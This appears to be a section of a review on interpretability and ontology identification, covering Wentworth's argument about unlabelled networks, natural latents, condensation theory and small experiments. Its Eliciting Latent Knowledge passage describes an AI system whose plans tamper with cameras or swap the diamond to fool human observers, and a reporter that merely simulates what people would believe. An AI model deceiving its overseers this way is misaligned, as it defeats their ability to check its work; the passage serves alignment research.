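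Such a measure is hard to define because the result depends on the baseline. When Bushnaq and colleagues scaled each component by its estimated importance, the loss was 2.99 nats per token, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Guessing at random among the model's 50,277 tokens gives a loss of 10.83 nats, so the components account for about 97% of the model's improvement over guessing. But the original model reached a loss of 2.99 after about 9% of its training, so measured by training time, the components miss most of what training achieved.

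A measure for Bayesian models would also need to penalise complexity, or the trivial model that gives prior probability 1 to the network's own distribution would get a perfect score. The penalty would also lower the scores of the linear machines based on low logit rank, which need thousands of dimensions.

One could penalise a model for the number of bits needed to describe it, but that number depends on what one describes. The lookup table for ten coin flips takes 1,023 entries to describe as a computation, but its implicit model needs only a flat prior and the coin-flip likelihood. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the question of what to describe for their components.

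## Finding what a recovered variable refers to

Suppose a method recovered an explicit model from a predictor, as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables each one directly depends on, together with tables of probabilities. The nodes for latent variables would have no names, so someone would still have to work out what each one stands for.

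### A network without labels

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), Wentworth argues that this problem is basically the same for a Bayesian network as for a neural one. His example is a textbook network in which the season influences both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The network looks easy to understand only because of its labels, which the calculations never use. The same diagram could describe how the season affects someone's exercise and room temperature, which both affect their sleep, which in turn affects their productivity. If we replace the labels with random strings, the network makes the same predictions, but a reader can no longer tell what they are about.

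Wentworth sees interpretability as the task of connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world. Researchers who find a neuron that responds to trees have to check that it does so reliably. A node labelled "tree" needs the same check, but people may skip it because of the label. Statisticians have had a similar worry about factor analysis, which explains correlations between measurements, such as test scores, by a few latent factors. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators name the factors and then imply that they are real. In Everitt's view, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for the correlations between certain tests.

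Commenters mostly accepted Wentworth's argument but thought he had overstated it. One pointed out that an explicit model may need far fewer parameters. A model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one with 5,000, although having fewer helps little if the choice is between a trillion and a quadrillion. Another commenter expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as neural networks, except where someone understands the process well or the data are too noisy to support a complicated model.

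Another reply was that engineers can train the parts of an explicit model separately, so they know what each part's output should represent. In a driving system, for example, they can train one part to find lane boundaries and another to plan a route. Wentworth agreed that this makes explicit models easier to interpret, but saw the difference as one of degree.

A model recovered from a trained predictor would lack this last advantage, because nobody chose what its parts would represent. It would still have some labels, since we know what the observed variables are. Those labels are enough for the coin-flip program, where the latent variable θ is just the long-run fraction of heads. But in the vault example, we may know how a variable affects the camera images and still not know whether it stands for the diamond or for a picture of it.

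### Translating between two models

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a version of the vault example in which an AI system guards the diamond. Its predictor forecasts the camera footage each plan would produce, and the system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. The search might find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To detect this, the paper proposes training a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that reads its internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

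They analyse a simple case in which the predictor makes its forecasts by inference in one Bayesian network and people understand the vault through another. They would not trust a training method that fails in this case, although real predictors would be messier. The human network has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a separate node for the contents of each point in space.

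The direct translator, the reporter they hope for, looks through those points for the diamond and sets the human node to match. The human simulator, the one they fear, uses only the plan and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a perfect screen, and the predictor's network gives a 95% probability that the diamond is gone. The direct translator gives a 5% probability that it is still there. If a person watching the footage would be 99% sure that the diamond was safe, the human simulator gives 99%.

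People can label training examples only when they know what happened, as with a clumsy theft in plain view. Both reporters answer those examples correctly, so they have the same training loss. If people sometimes label examples wrongly, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the two. For instance, one person could plan tampering designed to fool other people and then provide the correct label. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would mislabel this example. But one that simulated a more thorough observer, who checked for every trick a person could think of, would get it right, though it would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands.

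They also considered penalising the human simulator for its complexity, since it needs a model of everything a person believes, while the direct translator only has to locate a few concepts. This fails if the predictor's network is large enough, because the direct translator may need a longer program to get from atoms to diamonds than from solid objects to diamonds, whereas the human simulator stays the same size. A penalty on computing time looked more promising, because the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. However, it would work only if simulating a person required a lot of computation on some training questions, and they left open whether anyone could construct such a data set.

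Researchers can avoid relying on fallible human judgements by planting the facts themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a language model to have different chosen behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes all the copies describe what they learned. The add-on also worked on models that other people had trained in very different ways. This is encouraging for trained reporters, but a model's own behaviour is easier to plant than knowledge of a theft that no person could detect.

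### When no variable matches

A direct translator can work only if each human concept is some function of the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding these functions ontology identification. The task is hard when there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the human's model and the predictor's use such different variables that no node in the predictor's network matches the human concept.

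The standard example is a predictor that represents only atoms. It has no node for the diamond, but a long enough calculation could identify the diamond from the atoms. A predictor could also work at a higher level than people do, for instance by forecasting social trends from principles that don't involve individuals' beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches, where the predictor's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours and may have no short explanation.

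Mismatch also undermined one of Christiano and colleagues' proposals, in which people would adopt whatever changes to their own network gave the best predictions. The best network might have no nodes for diamonds or robbers, so people who adopted it could no longer use it to label examples. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe and the program that renders it as video. People who studied the code might eventually see how it corresponds to familiar objects, and the correspondence might then be obvious. But the researchers wanted a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any network, and did not have one.

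### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of another's. They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines hers if it meets two conditions:

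- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other, given the latent variable.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is an example when X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the other.

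Bob's latent variable only has to satisfy mediation. It must therefore contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, because otherwise X₁ and X₂ would still be dependent given its value. Because Alice's latent variable satisfies redundancy, it is part of this shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. If Bob's variable is also natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the values.

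Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no other latent variables have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. Many models can make the same predictions, but if a natural latent exists, every model that explains how the two observations are related must contain it in some form.

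Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem includes error terms. If Bob's variable fails mediation by at most a bits, and each observation leaves at most b bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most a + 2b bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias and a flat prior. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often (the majority side), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so a = 0. You can nearly always tell from the second batch which side was the majority in the first, unless the bias is within about 0.03 of 1/2, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side, and the actual amount is about 0.04 bits.

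The winning side is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If heads won the first batch by a wide margin, it will probably win the second by a wide margin too. The bias satisfies mediation, but no finite batch determines it exactly. We could round the bias to the tenth of the range from 0 to 1 that it falls in. Each batch then leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value, but the batches still share about 1 bit of information given that value, compared with 3.9 bits without it. Finer rounding reduces this shared information but increases the uncertainty about the rounded value. So even the bias of a coin is only roughly natural after 1,000 flips.

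How we divide up the observations also matters. A single roll of a die tells us little about its bias, so redundancy fails badly if we count each roll as a separate observation. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500.

### When predictions only roughly agree

The theorem allows small errors in the two conditions but not small differences between Alice's and Bob's predictions. Wentworth and Lorell themselves gave a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose X₁ is a random message of a million bits and X₂ is what arrives at the other end of a channel. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies the message perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that it outputs random noise. Each assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the other's view.

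The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the two ends have nothing in common. Both variables meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

Some commenters thought concepts ought to behave this way, since a short piece of evidence can rightly change how someone understands a whole system. Wentworth and Lorell found a partial repair, which is to build each latent variable by redrawing every observation at random, given the others. Alice and Bob then roughly agree on what each value would imply about the message, though they still expect very different values. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a version of this for other cases, with a bound that gets worse as the number of observations grows. Wentworth has also said that a version of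 the theorem based on the lengths of computer programs still holds when agreement is only approximate.

The gap matters for recovering a predictor's model because a person and a neural network never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues showed that a small KL divergence causes a similar problem when comparing two networks' representations.

### Which concepts qualify

The best candidates for what a recovered variable refers to are properties that leave traces in many places, such as the temperature of a gas or the colour of a bicycle, which is visible in many small patches of a photograph. Properties that stay fixed while everything around them changes are also good candidates, because we can estimate them from observations at two widely separated times.

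A commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* noted that translating a human concept only requires the AI's latent variable and the human concept to satisfy one condition each. If the AI's variable satisfies mediation and the human concept satisfies redundancy, the AI's variable determines the human one. The commenter added that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings do not determine.

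For example, suppose two cameras watch the vault and either one normally shows whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence is redundant. A thief who puts a screen in front of both cameras breaks this condition. If such thefts happen once in 1,000 cases, each camera leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond's presence on average, and by the theorem, any variable that mediates between the cameras determines whether the diamond is there to within 0.023 bits. But a variable that recorded only what the cameras appear to show could satisfy this bound and be wrong about every hidden theft. The guarantee is therefore weakest for hidden thefts, the case for which Christiano and colleagues wanted a reporter.

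### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that every observation reveals, but most concepts apply to only part of what we observe. For example, if the first two words of a text share one topic and the last two share an unrelated one, no natural latent covers all four words, because no word reveals both topics.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with such cases by giving each latent variable a scope, the set of observations it helps to explain. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares the latent variables to notebooks at an information desk, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched small. Information that several answers share should go into one notebook with several tags, because otherwise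 the clerk fetches it more than once.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks the topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Each word contains two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. If we store the words separately, answering a question about the first two requires four bits, although together they contain only three. If we store the topic once, with all three words as its scope, the same question requires three bits, and every other question also requires as few bits as possible.

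Eisenstat proved that if two sets of latent variables both come close enough to the lowest possible cost for every question, they must contain roughly the same information at roughly the same scopes. In the three-word example, the topic is also a natural latent, since each word reveals it. The new theorem adds a similar guarantee for whole systems of concepts, including those that divide broad categories into finer ones.

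However, some data have no good condensation. If two bits are random and a third records whether they differ, the three together contain only two bits of information. No two of them share any information, so nothing belongs in a shared notebook. If each bit is stored separately, answering a question about all three requires reading three bits instead of two, and any other arrangement requires reading too many bits for some smaller question. Demski points out that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and finds its rule for fetching notebooks artificial.

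Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes cases where concepts may not match one to one. For example, a model of a visual scene might have one variable for the rough shape of a tree and others for its branches. If the branches are nearly as large as the tree, the theory's conditions for keeping these variables apart may fail. In a random walk, two people could each summarise the path by recording its position at a different set of times. Each recorded position is nearly determined by a few of the other person's positions together, but not by any one of them. Eisenstat thinks such few-to-one matches may still be informative, and asks for less artificial examples that satisfy the theory.

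### Tests on trained networks

Kirchner calculated condensation costs for features taken from small language models, using text from simple children's stories. Some features came from sparse autoencoders and others from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. On eight-word story openings, autoencoder features had the lowest costs, followed by PCA features and then random directions, in both a four-layer transformer and GPT-2 small. The best autoencoder feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about all eight words.

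The methods ranked differently on a task where GPT-2 had to notice that the first word of a list had reappeared. The concept shared by the two positions was the identity of that word, which was one of 50. Kirchner allowed each method only a few yes-or-no features. The autoencoder used each feature to detect a single word, while PCA's features divided the words into broad groups, which revealed more about the word's identity. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing the words separately, perhaps because word positions are a poor way to divide up ordinary text.

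These experiments show that the cost can help compare ways of describing a network. They don't test Eisenstat's theorem. Kirchner suggests testing it by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts at the same scopes.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) searched for high-level variables in a small network that had learned a divisibility task. The search didn't require a proposed model or a list of concepts, but naming the variables it found did require such a list. One variable had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the researchers had listed in advance. Two other concepts matched less well, scoring 0.55 and 0.32 on a related measure, compared with at most 0.14 for control concepts. The researchers found the remaining results hard to interpret, because a poor match might mean that the network solves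 the problem in a way they hadn't thought of.

For natural latents, the evidence from networks is less direct. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests a quantity that may be easier for a computer to optimise than the two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell also cite findings that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. A critic of the broader idea objects that today's networks all learn from human photographs, text and code, so their similarity may reflect shared training data rather than concepts that any mind would need. Wentworth warns against applying the theory directly to language models, and thinks anyone who tries is probably "very deeply confused" about both.
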